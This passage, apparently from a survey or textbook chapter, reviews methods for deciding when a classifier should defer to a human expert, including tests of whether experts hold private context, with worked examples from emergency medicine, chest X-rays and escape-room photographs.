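Fitting two models can go wrong if the classifier is too simple to do well everywhere. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with a majority and a minority population, where the classifier and the deferral rule can each draw only one straight boundary. The expert classifies the majority perfectly. In one part of the majority, only a complicated curve separates the classes, and the expert can work out that curve. In the other part, the classes overlap, and the expert relies on side information. For the minority, a straight boundary is the best possible classifier. Another straight boundary separates the two populations.

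A classifier trained without the expert is trained to minimize average error over everyone, so its boundary will probably fit neither the majority nor the minority well. A perfect deferral rule would then send the majority to the expert and leave the minority to a poor classifier. The classifier would do better to ignore the majority and fit the minority well, but it can learn to do this only if its training takes the expert into account.

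The problem here comes more from s(x), the model's shortfall, than from private context. A flexible classifier with plenty of data could fit both the minority and the majority.

Joint training does not automatically solve the problem. Mozannar and Sontag simulated 200 data sets similar to this example, again with only straight boundaries, and their joint loss did no better than two separate models. A modified loss beat the separate models by 6.4 points on average. It drops the classification term for every case the expert got right, so the classifier learns mainly from the expert's mistakes.

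The modified loss, however, no longer leads to the optimal rule. In group A, the weight on "no" falls from 0.95 to 0.095, which is the share of cases where the answer is "no" and the expert gets it wrong. The weight on "defer" is still 0.86. With unlimited data, the network would defer groups A, B and C, and the pair would be right 80 percent of the time, compared with 81.5 percent for the model alone. Mozannar and Sontag tune the strength of the classification term on held-out data.

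In 2023, Mozannar and other colleagues showed that the original loss can miss a linear classifier and linear deferral rule that are perfect together, and they proposed a replacement that finds them. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) proves that the replacement also leads to the optimal rule when the models are flexible enough, which had been an open question.

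### Why model uncertainty marks only candidates

All these methods use the expert's past answers. A hospital that has only features and outcomes can't, in general, find where the expert is better by deferring wherever its model is unsure. In groups B and C, for example, the outcome occurs half the time, so the model is as uncertain as it can be in both. Yet the expert is right 82 percent of the time in group B and 50 percent in group C.

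A second hospital could have exactly the same distribution of features and outcomes, but with the cue decisive in group C and irrelevant in group B. A method that uses only features and outcomes, however sophisticated, cannot distinguish the two hospitals. Yet deferring to the expert only in group B is optimal at the first hospital and gains nothing at the second.

Deferring both groups is safe in this example, because the expert does no worse than the model in group C, but it wastes half of the expert's time. If the expert can take only 15 percent of all cases and receives a random half of each group, the pair's accuracy rises from 0.815 to 0.839, instead of the 0.863 it would reach by deferring only group B. Deferring both groups in full would lower accuracy from 0.863 to 0.848 if the expert trusted a misleading cue in group C and was right only 40 percent of the time there.

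Deferring when the model is uncertain is the oldest approach in this field. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) traces it to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, on classifiers that may decline to answer. If declining incurs a fixed loss c and a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1, the classifier should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. This is the optimal deferral rule for an expert who is right with the same probability, 1 − c, at every input. If the expert's accuracy, P(M = Y | x), varies with x, it must replace the fixed threshold, and Chow's rule provides no way to estimate it.

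The inputs worth deferring to the expert are still mostly those where the best model is uncertain, because private context can improve little on a prediction that is almost certain. Finding which of these uncertain inputs the expert handles better requires the expert's record. Uncertainty is a less dependable filter for a badly trained model, which can be confidently wrong on inputs where any competent expert would help.

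The record adds more to the filter in some cases than in others. Shah and colleagues compared ways of choosing which chest X-rays a radiologist should review when there is time for only some. One score measured how close the model's probability was to the point where the decision would change. Another also predicted what the radiologist was likely to say and how much that would improve the decision. The second score did better when many reviews could change the decision, and about as well as the first when few could.

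### The broken leg defeats every feature-based rule

Even a perfect record of the expert's answers cannot help in a case like Meehl's professor. Suppose the only feature is the day of the week. The professor has a broken leg and stays home on 1 percent of nights, regardless of the day. Otherwise, the professor goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays and 20 percent of other nights. The model predicts that the professor will go out on Fridays and stay home on other nights. The expert hears about every broken leg and is always right on those nights. On all other nights, the expert follows the model but reverses 5 percent of its answers at random.

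| | Fridays | Other nights |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 0.891 | 0.802 |
| Expert's accuracy | 0.861 | 0.772 |
| Model's accuracy with a broken leg | 0 | 1 |
| Expert's accuracy with a broken leg | 1 | 1 |
| Model, with the expert only on broken-leg nights | 0.901 | 0.802 |

The expert is about 3 points less accurate than the model both on Fridays and on other nights, so the optimal rule never defers to the expert. But on a Friday when the person being classified has a broken leg, the expert is certain to be right and the model is certain to be wrong. More data would not change the rule, because these accuracies are already exact.

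The cue has to be both rare and unrelated to the features for this to happen. If a share ρ of Fridays involves a broken leg, the expert's advantage on Fridays is

ρ − 0.04 · (1 − ρ),

since the expert gains a full point of probability when the leg is broken and loses 0.04 to random reversals when it isn't. Deferring pays once ρ exceeds about 3.8 percent. Suppose the features also recorded recent ski trips, and one professor in five came home from skiing with a broken leg. On a Friday after a ski trip the expert would be right 89 percent of the time and the model 72 percent, and the rule would defer.

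Nalisnick and colleagues give the general version of this limit. The best rule that uses only the features performs worse than the best rule that also uses the private context, unless the context never changes whether the expert is more accurate than the model at a given x. They also point out a tension in seeking a finer rule, because a deferral system that can follow what the expert knows more closely has less need for the expert.

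The loss in accuracy from a rare cue is small because it cannot exceed the cue's frequency. On Fridays it is 1 point. The loss matters more when one kind of error is much worse than the other, as when the rare fact is the reason a patient should not go home.

### What the expert has to say

A system could also ask the expert about every case and use the reply as another input, instead of handing over the decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can help, using an example with four classes. The model sees one yes-or-no feature, the expert sees another, and the two features together determine the class. The model and the expert can each narrow the four classes to two but then have to guess, so no deferral rule is right more than half the time. A system that receives both features is always right. In this example, the system could also use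 the expert's guess in place of the expert's feature, because the guess reveals which two classes the expert was choosing between.

The professor's case has only two classes, and the expert's yes or no alone is not enough to improve the prediction. On a Friday, the expert says "no" on 1 percent of nights because of a broken leg and on about 5 percent by mistake. When the expert says "no", the professor stays home only a quarter of the time, so a system given nothing else from the expert should still predict a trip to the movies. By the measure of Shah and colleagues, asking this expert for a yes or no has no value on any night, even though the expert knows when the professor's leg is broken.

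The expert therefore has to either report the broken leg or override the model only when there is one. On a Friday, a justified override turns a wrong prediction into a right one, while an unfounded override on an ordinary night cuts the chance of being right from 90 percent to 10. Overriding improves accuracy as long as there are fewer than five unfounded overrides for every four justified ones. The expert in this example makes five mistakes for each broken leg, so they would have to be much more selective about overriding the model than about giving their own answers.

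### No free lunch without joint data

A calibrated expert who is completely certain can safely override a model, even without a track record. This case is an exception to the no-free-lunch theorem of Peng and colleagues. Under the theorem, any other fixed strategy for combining the parties' probabilities can do worse than every party, unless it always follows the same one. The theorem covers strategies that do not use the features.

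The proof shows how to construct a population in which a given strategy fails. Take again the strategy of following whoever is more confident. If the expert says 80 percent and the model says 25, the expert is further from 50, so the strategy returns "yes". Now consider these 16 cases:

| Number of cases | Expert's probability | Model's probability | Outcome occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 25% | No |
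| 12 | 80% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | 100% | 25% | Yes |

Both the expert and the model are calibrated. The outcome occurs in 12 of the 15 cases where the expert gives a probability of 80 percent, and in 1 of the 4 cases where the model gives 25 percent. The strategy is wrong in the top row and right in the other two, and gets 13 cases right in total. The expert also gets 13 right, and the model gets 15.

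In a second set of 16 cases with the roles swapped, the strategy again gets 13 right, the model 13 and the expert 15. Over all 32 cases, each party is right 28 times and the strategy only 26. The same construction can make any strategy less accurate than either party if the strategy overrules the expert at one combination of probabilities and the model at another.

Calibration does not prevent this, because it describes each party's predictions separately. In the first set, the expert predicts 80 percent for 15 cases and the outcome occurs in 12 of them, but it occurs in none of the 3 where the model predicts 25 percent. Neither party's track record alone would reveal this, since detecting it requires data that include both predictions and the outcome for each case.

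The theorem does not cover a rule learned from such data, because the rule was not fixed before the population was seen. Someone with a record of the 32 cases would notice that the outcome never occurs when one party's estimate is 80 percent and the other's is 25 percent, and could answer "no" in those cases and always be right. Learning to defer uses the same kind of data, and its rules can also use the features. The optimal deferral rule follows the more accurate party at every x, so its overall accuracy is at least as high as either party's.

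The theorem applies only to two-class problems scored by the number of errors. Peng and colleagues note that under squared error, averaging the parties' probabilities never does worse than the worst party, and that the theorem does not obviously extend to more than two classes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that when the errors of the human and the AI are too strongly correlated, no way of aggregating their answers beats the better of the two. That result does not cover discussions in which the parties come up with new answers, which is how a broken leg would normally be discovered.

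A hospital can rely on joint data only while they describe its current cases and experts. A hospital that borrows a deferral rule from elsewhere, or keeps its own after most of its doctors have left, is applying a fixed rule to a new population. The new doctors may ask patients different questions and may beat the model on different inputs.

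## Tests of whether experts know something the features omit

Before deciding which inputs to send to its doctors, a hospital can check whether the doctors' answers contain any information that the features lack. Alur and colleagues devised a statistical test for this.

Their null hypothesis is

Y ⊥ M | X,

which means that among cases with the same features, the outcome and the expert's answer are independent. Someone who already knows X would then learn nothing more about Y by hearing M. Under this hypothesis doctors may still be good at reading the features. They may even gather plenty of private context, as long as it has no bearing on the outcome or never affects their answers.

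### Swapping answers between matched cases

Suppose two patients have the same nine values on the bleeding score. The doctor admits the first and sends the second home, and only the first turns out to need care. If the null hypothesis is true, the doctor was just as likely to make the two decisions the other way round, and got them right by luck. A single pair proves little, so the test uses many:

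1. Pair the two cases with the most similar features, then the next two, and so on until there are L separate pairs.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two answers. Leave the features and outcomes alone.
3. Count the expert's errors in the swapped data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times. The p-value is roughly the share of swapped data sets with fewer errors than the real one, with ties broken at random.

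When the two cases in each pair have identical features, the test works without any model of how doctors decide or what causes the outcome. Under the null hypothesis, given the features, the outcomes and the two answers in each pair, both ways of assigning the answers to the cases are equally likely. Randomly swapping answers within pairs therefore produces data sets with the same distribution as the real one, so the real data are no more likely to have the fewest errors than any of the K swapped sets. A small p-value counts against the null hypothesis whatever algorithm the hospital might train on those features.

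When answers and outcomes are yes-or-no, most pairs don't affect the result, because a swap changes the number of errors only if the two patients had different outcomes and the doctor gave them different answers. The test amounts to counting how often the doctor gave the right answer for both patients in such pairs, which should be about half the time under the null hypothesis.

Near matches are riskier. Suppose two patients differ slightly in hemoglobin, and the doctor admits the one with the lower reading, who does turn out to need care. Swapping the answers makes the doctor look worse, although the doctor may have used nothing but the recorded hemoglobin. Alur and colleagues bound the chance of a false rejection at significance level α by

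α + 1 − (1 − ε)^L + 1/(K + 1),

where ε is the furthest that the true chance of a swap departs from one half in any pair. For identical pairs ε is zero. If the odds can be as uneven as 51 to 49, the middle part of the bound is already 63 percentage points with 100 pairs. That is a worst case, but the danger is real. In a simulation with three features, 500 cases and an expert with no private context, Alur and colleagues forced every case into a pair and falsely rejected the null hypothesis in all 50 runs.

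### The emergency-room study

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who came to three hospitals in one academic health system between 2014 and 2018. They treated the emergency physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome. About 42 percent of patients had an adverse outcome, meaning they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back with bleeding within 30 days.

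They compared the physicians' decisions with simple rules that admit every patient whose Glasgow-Blatchford score is above a threshold. In the table, sensitivity is the share of patients with an adverse outcome whom the rule admits, and specificity is the share of patients without one whom it sends home.

| Rule | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
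| Score above 0 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Score above 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Score above 2 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Score above 7 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The physicians were less accurate than every rule except the most cautious one. The permutation test nevertheless found strong evidence that they knew something the nine inputs left out:

| Pairs | Pairs in which a swap changes the number of errors | Of these, pairs the physicians had the right way round | p-value |
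|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | < 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | < 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | < 0.001 |

In the 1,808 pairs, a swap would have added errors in 66 and removed errors in only 4. Although 265 of the pairs were only near matches, the first thousand matched exactly, and among those a swap would have added errors in 42 of the 44 pairs where it changed the number of errors. If a swap were equally likely to add or remove errors, the chance of a result at least this lopsided would be less than one in a billion. The p-value in the table cannot get that low because Alur and colleagues generated only 1,000 swapped data sets.

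### Less accurate, but still informative

Much of the accuracy gap comes from the physicians trying to avoid sending home patients who would have an adverse outcome. Out of 1,000 such patients, about 420 have an adverse outcome. By the rounded figures above, the physicians send home about 4 of the 420 and needlessly admit about 440 other patients. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 sends home about 113 of the 420 and needlessly admits about 93 others. The physicians' decisions are better if missing a patient is more than about three times as bad as a needless admission, and most doctors would surely say it is.

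Caution doesn't fully justify the physicians' admissions, though, because admitting only patients who score above 1 has nearly the same sensitivity and sends noticeably more patients home.

The permutation test avoids this argument about how to weigh the two kinds of error. Each swap that changes the number of errors either adds one missed patient and one needless admission or removes one of each, so the two counts in the table would be the same whatever the weights.

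A cautious doctor can be inaccurate and still informative. For example, ten patients have identical features, and two of them need care. Discharging all ten would be right eight times. A doctor who admits seven, including the two who need care, is right only five times. But none of the three patients sent home needs care, compared with two of the seven admitted, so the doctor's decisions contain information that no model could get from the features.

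Whether that information is useful depends on how bad each type of error is. If missing a patient who needs care is as bad as a needless admission, the hospital should still discharge the seven patients the doctor admitted, since only 29 percent of them need care. If missing a patient is five times as bad, the hospital should admit anyone with a risk above one in six. Using the doctor's decisions, it can then safely send home three of the ten patients it would otherwise admit.

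Shah and colleagues' main objection to tests of this kind is that the information an expert adds may not improve decisions. They used a study in which five radiologists read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, giving 25 combinations of reader and condition. The readings added a good deal of predictive information to a model's probabilities. When false positives and false negatives were equally bad, the images on which a reader added more information also tended to be those on which the reading improved the decision, with an average correlation of 0.48. When a correct negative was worth five times a correct positive, the same readings had no estimated decision value on any image in 18 of the 25 combinations.

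That study used the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the ground truth, so part of what each reader added may have been a shared habit of reading X-rays, though this doesn't affect the basic objection.

### Private compared with what?

The bleeding study shows that physicians knew something beyond nine coarse inputs, which do not include age. A physician could produce a significant result just by admitting older patients more readily, even though every hospital record contains the patient's age and any model could use it.

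Even the nine inputs leave out recorded information, because the score sorts hemoglobin, blood urea nitrogen and blood pressure into a few bands and reduces pulse to a yes or no. Two patients in the same band can have quite different lab results, which the physician can read. Alur and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the original measurements. No two patients had identical measurements, but among the 1,000 closest pairs, 36 swaps added errors and 6 removed them. Those pairs were very close, so the exact readings probably don't explain the result. Using all 1,808 pairs included some poor matches, which makes that version of the test much less trustworthy.

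One of their simulations shows how much a finding can depend on the choice of features. The expert was much less accurate than the algorithm but used a cue that the algorithm didn't have. The test rejected the null hypothesis in 94 percent of simulated data sets. When the researchers added the cue to the features, the rejection rate fell to 3 percent, about what chance would produce.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied the same patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. They motivate the analysis by imagining patients with identical electronic health records, but they too matched patients only on the nine inputs. These physicians seem likely to add something to a model trained on the whole record, because they can learn more by talking to and examining a patient, but nobody has yet shown this.

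A hospital can also match patients on a model's prediction alone, which produces many more exact pairs. In the bleeding data, matching on the total score gave 71 swaps that added errors and 5 that removed them. With this matching, a rejection means only that the expert adds something to that model, perhaps by using a recorded fact that the model handled badly.

### From the average patient to particular inputs

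The test combines all its pairs into one p-value, so it cannot show which patients benefit from a physician's judgment. Identifying them is hard with the data in the 2024 paper, where 2,893 of the patients fell into 669 groups with identical inputs, about four patients per group on average. Testing every group separately requires a much stricter standard of evidence, because some groups will show an apparent benefit by chance. With the usual correction for 669 tests, an exact permutation test could not reach significance in any group of fewer than 17 patients, even if the physician sorted them perfectly.

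Grouping patients by total score locates the signal in physicians' decisions a little better, but only relative to the score. With these larger groups, Alur and colleagues found that the decisions predicted adverse outcomes within most score levels, including those just above and below 2 and those from 6 to 11. As a compromise, they form indistinguishable subsets, within which no model from a chosen class predicts the outcome appreciably better than a constant.

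Even the single p-value is hard to get when there are many features. In Alur and colleagues' theory, the distance between matched cases shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of cases and d the number of features. With nine continuous features, halving the distance takes about 500 times as many cases. A hospital with hundreds of lab values and notes per patient will not find close matches this way.

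Better statistics can only partly solve this problem. Alur and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters that testing conditional independence is impossible in full generality. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) studies shuffling within groups of similar cases and gives an upper limit on the power of any valid test when cases rarely share the same features. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence: an adaptive binning perspective* (2026) uses groups that adapt to the data. Under a simple linear model, larger groups bring diminishing returns in power, which gives some support for using pairs.

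A failure to reject may be only weak evidence that the expert knows nothing the features omit, because the test can need many cases to detect such knowledge. In simulations where the features were useless, Alur and colleagues needed 1,200 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it in an expert who was right about 60 percent of the time. With 200 cases, the expert had to be right about 75 percent of the time for the same chance of detection.

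### When the decision changes the outcome

The test assumes that the expert's answer has no effect on the outcome. A weather forecast meets this condition. A doctor's decision to admit a patient may not, because an admitted patient is more likely to get a procedure than an identical patient at home. Some outcomes may also be missing. Outcomes that researchers can see only after certain past decisions are called *selective labels*. For example, a college learns the grades only of the applicants it admitted.

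Both problems could make the emergency physicians look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues point out that a different specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed a procedure, and that they themselves could see when discharged patients came back. They could not see visits to another hospital system, and they counted patients who went elsewhere as correctly discharged unless they knew of a death. Still, the labels would have to be wrong in more than 50 of the 66 favorable pairs to make the result insignificant, which is hard to believe.

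The problem invalidates the test in settings where the expert acts in order to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to advisers at Georgia State University, who met regularly with students and chose among 20 kinds of intervention, such as correcting a schedule or recommending career counseling. The paper proves that data on features, actions and outcomes alone can't establish that an adviser used private context to choose an action that helped. An action and an outcome may go together because the action worked, because the adviser knew something about the student, or both.

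Five interventions were associated with later grades or re-enrollment beyond what the features predicted. Three were associated with lower grades, perhaps because advisers spotted trouble that the features didn't capture, or perhaps because the advice did harm. Recommending a schedule was associated with re-enrollment, but students who already plan to return are more likely to ask for a schedule.

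The five interventions made up two-thirds of everything the advisers did, and Schechtman and colleagues describe them as potentially "expertly targeted". This seems generous, because all five p-values were between 0.04 and 0.05 after correction for multiple tests. The features also described students when they first enrolled, so an adviser who merely looked up last term's grades would have had "private" context. The advisers' written notes are better evidence because they mention health, money and family circumstances, which an enrollment record is unlikely to contain.

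### Measuring what the information is worth

When matching fails, a researcher can train one model to predict the outcome from the features and another to predict it from the features plus the expert's answer. If the second model predicts new cases better, the expert's answer adds predictive information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses this comparison to check for private context, treating people's unaided decisions as a stand-in for what they know.

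Guo and colleagues make the same comparison in payoffs, which deals with part of the objection from Shah and colleagues. Their value of some information V to a party whose decision is D is

R(D, V) − R(D),

where R is the best average payoff anyone could get from the information in brackets. Information that the party has already used has no further value. To estimate the difference, they train a model with V and another without it, choose the best action under each, and compare the payoffs. The models need to be well calibrated, since the calculation takes their probabilities at face value.

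Guo and colleagues applied the measure in both directions to radiologists' reports and five image models that detect heart problems, using blood tests as the truth. Each model added value to the reports, and vice versa. The reports may have added value because the radiologists had private context about the patients, or because they saw things in the images that the models missed. The study can't separate these explanations because it compared the reports only with the models' predictions.

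Their main experiment tested whether people benefit more from a model that uses information they lack. They asked 421 online participants to guess the sale prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with a model's prediction. Participants saw six features, two of them disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people could make little use of them. One model used all six features, with noise added to hold its accuracy down. The other used only the four that people could understand. Both models were off by about 14 percent on average, but the first could have reduced the error of people's own guesses by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the second.

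| Explanation shown | Error reduction, six-feature model | Error reduction, four-feature model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 points | 6.33 points |
| Standard | 5.88 points | 6.22 points |
| Standard, plus highlights of what the model adds | 6.94 points | 5.31 points |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the model with more complementary information helped people more, but their figures support this only when the explanation highlighted the features that gave the model its advantage. Without the highlights, people did slightly better with the model that had less complementary information. Across all conditions, the average reductions were 6.24 and 5.96 points, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.555).

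In the experiment, the model had the extra information, whereas with private context the human has it. The experiment also concerned prices rather than classes, and it measured improvement over unaided guesses, which is easier to achieve than beating the model alone. Even so, the difficulty it revealed probably applies here too. One party can have valuable information that the other fails to use because they can't tell when to rely on it.

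## Methods that locate the inputs where human judgment adds something

The permutation test can't show which patients benefit from a doctor's judgment, and most groups of patients with identical features are too small to test separately. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) therefore form larger groups. Patients in a group may have quite different features, as long as no model the hospital might use can predict which of them will have the outcome. They then check whether the doctor can predict the outcome within each group.

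### Indistinguishable subsets

The method starts from a class of models, F, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. A set S of inputs is *α-indistinguishable* if every model f in F satisfies

|Cov( f(X), Y | X ∈ S )| ≤ α.

The covariance measures how much a model's predictions and the outcomes vary together across the cases in S. Predictions and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, so its absolute value cannot exceed 0.25. If α is close to zero, the models' predictions are almost no help in identifying which cases in S have the outcome.

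A *multicalibrated partition* divides all inputs into subsets of this kind. A patient's subset may still be highly informative about their risk, since the outcome could occur in 5 percent of patients in one subset and 90 percent in another. But once the subset is known, the models in F provide almost no further information about that risk.

What a finding means depends on the choice of F. If F contains only one risk score, patients with the same score form a subset, and an expert who does well there has added something to that score and perhaps to nothing else. At the other extreme, F contains every possible function of the features. With α = 0, the outcome then has the same probability at every input in S, and the law of total covariance gives

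Cov( M, Y | S ) = E[ Cov( M, Y | X ) | S ].

Any link between the expert's answers and the outcomes must then exist among cases with the same features, and such a link requires private context. Real classes lie between these extremes, so an expert may do well either because of private context or because the expert reads the features in a way that no model in F can. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish the two.

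### Computing the partition

With only a few models, the subsets are easy to find. If a model's predictions barely vary within a subset, they cannot covary much with anything there. Specifically, a subset S is α-indistinguishable if no model's predictions within S differ by more than 4α. An analyst can list every model's prediction for each case and use a standard clustering algorithm to group cases with similar lists. This doesn't require retraining the models or seeing their training data.

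A class such as "all shallow trees" is infinite, so nobody can list its predictions. For such classes Alur and colleagues use an algorithm from Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*. It belongs to the family of boosting methods, which build a strong model out of many weak ones. The algorithm keeps a predictor h that rounds its predictions to, say, multiples of 0.1, and repeats two steps:

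1. For each value v, take the cases for which h predicts v, and find the model in F that best fits the outcomes of those cases alone.
2. Replace the prediction v with that model's predictions, and round again.

The algorithm stops when no replacement lowers the squared error noticeably. The cases that share a final prediction v form one subset. These subsets are indistinguishable because, if some model f still covaried with the outcome among the cases at v, adding a suitable multiple of f(x) to v would reduce the error on those cases, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

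Calibration alone is a weak requirement. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts the overall average for everyone, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between people. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within many groups at once.

Multicalibration can be a weak requirement if the groups are badly chosen. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that a constant prediction stays approximately multicalibrated for a very large number of randomly chosen groups. They prove that multicalibration with respect to a model class F guarantees the best possible predictor if and only if, wherever the true risk varies, some model in F predicts better than a constant. A hospital that chooses too weak a class may call patients indistinguishable when a slightly better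 model could tell them apart.

Theorists are still improving the algorithms. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that converts a randomized predictor into a deterministic one. A hospital would want a deterministic predictor so that patients with the same features always fall into the same subset.

### Regressing outcomes on the expert's answers

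For each subset, the analyst uses its past cases to fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the expert's answer alone. For a new case, the system finds the subset it belongs to, asks the expert, and applies that subset's regression to the answer. When the expert answers yes or no, each regression amounts to two numbers: how often the outcome occurred after a "yes" and how often after a "no".

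Alur and colleagues prove that for every subset k and every model f in F,

E_k[ (Y − γ_k − β_k M)² ] + 4 · Cov_k(M, Y)² ≤ E_k[ (Y − f(X))² ] + 2α,

where E_k and Cov_k refer to cases in subset k, and γ_k and β_k are the coefficients of the best-fitting regression. In words, the regression on the expert's answer has a smaller squared error in that subset than any model in F. The gain is at least four times the squared covariance between answer and outcome, minus a small allowance because the subset may not be perfectly indistinguishable.

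The proof has two steps. First, no model in F can improve on a constant prediction within the subset by more than 2α. Second, a regression on M improves on the constant by exactly Cov_k(M, Y)² / Var_k(M), and the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4.

In the earlier example with three groups, the better answer in group B depends on the cue. The covariance between the expert's answer and the outcome there is 0.16, and the regression lowers the squared error by 4 × 0.16², or about 0.102, from 0.250 to 0.148. The covariance is zero in group A, where the expert answers "no" except for random reversals, and in group C. The regression therefore gives the expert's answer no weight in either group.

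This works well only if B and C are separate subsets, but the boosting algorithm puts them together. The outcome occurs in half of each group, so a good predictor assigns both a probability of 50 percent. In the merged subset the covariance is 0.08, and the regression reduces squared error by only half as much as separate regressions would. The algorithm builds the partition from features and outcomes, and the expert's past answers come in only afterwards. Model uncertainty is limited as a guide for the same reason. A deferral rule trained on the expert's past answers could separate B from C.

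The definition allows finer partitions, since B and C are each indistinguishable on their own. But an analyst needs a reason to make the split. In their study of bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues say they offer no guidance for choosing among valid partitions.

The theorem also covers experts who give more than a yes or no. A hospital could train a model on doctors' free-text notes and use its prediction in place of M. The same bound holds if that prediction is calibrated within the subset. An expert could then report the broken leg itself instead of only answering "no."

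The covariance can also be used to test whether a model could replace the expert in a subset. Suppose F contains only yes-or-no models, and one of them fully accounts for what the expert knows in the subset, so that the expert's answer and the outcome are independent given its prediction. The covariance then cannot exceed √(α/2), which is 0.05 if α is 0.005. A larger covariance shows that no model in F can replace the expert there.

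### The chest X-ray study

Alur and colleagues tried the method on detecting atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. The X-rays came from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest images from Stanford Hospital. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (*CheXpert*, 2019) set aside 500 further examinations as a test. They took the majority vote of five radiologists as the truth and had three other radiologists read the same examinations for comparison. The class F consists of eight models that different teams had entered in a public competition.

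*CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) scores the models and three radiologists by the Matthews correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between yes-or-no answers and yes-or-no outcomes. It is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for uninformative ones. Over the whole test, the models averaged 0.587 and the radiologists 0.548, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Clustering the images by the models' answers produced two groups. All eight models answer "positive" for every image in the first group, which has 148 images. Constant answers have zero covariance with any variable, so this group is perfectly indistinguishable for this class of models. The models' answers vary across the other 352 images, and the clustering argument gives no guarantee for that group.

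On the 148 images, the three radiologists recognized 84.0, 72.6 and 93.4 percent of the positives, and 42.9, 47.6 and 19.0 percent of the negatives. The models classified every image as positive, so they recognized 100 percent of the positives and none of the negatives. Alur and colleagues conclude that radiologists outperform all eight algorithms on nearly 30 percent of patients.

They do not report the counts behind these rates, but only the combination of 106 positives and 42 negatives fits all six percentages. The rest of the table can be calculated from these two counts.

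| | Positives right (of 106) | Negatives right (of 42) | Total right (of 148) | Matthews correlation | Disease present after "no" | Disease present after "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model | 106 | 0 | 106 | 0 | – | 72% |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 | 0.28 | 49% | 79% |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 | 0.19 | 59% | 78% |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 | 0.19 | 47% | 74% |

Measured by accuracy, which counts all errors equally, two radiologists each get one more image right than the models, and the third gets nine fewer. If a hospital deferred these images to radiologist 1, it would get one more image right out of 500.

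The Matthews correlation makes the lead look much larger because it gives any constant answer a zero, even one that is right 72 percent of the time. In a group selected because every model gives the same answer, any reader with the slightest skill will therefore beat all the models on this measure. The radiologists' answers do carry information, since the chance of disease is 49 percent after a "no" from radiologist 1 and 79 percent after a "yes". But this is weaker than the claim that the radiologists "outperform" the models.

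The three radiologists saw only the X-ray, with no patient to question or examine, so the information they added was not private context in the usual sense. The correct labels were set by a vote of five other radiologists. The three may have read the images better than the models did, or shared reading habits with the five who voted. They may also have seen finer detail, because software often shrinks the images. Irvin and colleagues gave their model images of 320 by 320 pixels. Alur and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound on what radiologists can add, which is reasonable, since a doctor at the bedside would know more.

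The class F is also narrow because the analysis uses only the models' yes-or-no answers, although such models normally compute a probability first. An image that barely crossed a model's threshold and one that cleared it easily both count as "positive". The probabilities might separate some of the 42 negatives from the 106 positives without a radiologist's input.

Alur and colleagues report a similar pattern for two other findings, fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) and consolidation, with at least two radiologists ahead of the algorithms on a sizable minority of patients. They describe the radiologists as no better than the algorithms overall. This is doubtful for pleural effusion, because Rajpurkar and colleagues found that the radiologists scored significantly higher than the average model on the whole test (0.671 against 0.621). The results for the remaining two conditions looked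 similar, but there were too few cases to be sure.

### The escape-room photographs

In a second test, the humans did see more than the models. For *Algorithmic and human prediction of success in human collaboration from visual features*, Saveski, Awad and colleagues (2021) collected photographs of more than 43,000 groups who had just played an escape-room game, in which a team has an hour to solve puzzles and get out of a locked room. The groups held up signs showing whether they had escaped. The researchers blurred the signs and asked online participants to guess the result. Some participants first practiced on 4, 8 or 12 photographs with the answers revealed.

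The models received only a list of features that software had extracted from the photographs, such as the number of people, their estimated ages, how much they smiled and how close together they stood. Posture and anything else the software did not measure were private context for the viewers. A model given the whole image would remove much of this advantage.

Participants without practice were right 58 percent of the time, and those who practiced on 12 photographs were right 67 percent of the time. The best of five standard algorithms was right about 72 percent of the time. The published overlaps between the participants' answers and this algorithm's imply that the best-trained group was right on about 57 percent of the photographs the algorithm got wrong. People who used only the algorithm's cues, but less skillfully, would tend to get those photographs wrong too, so the participants were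 probably noticing something else.

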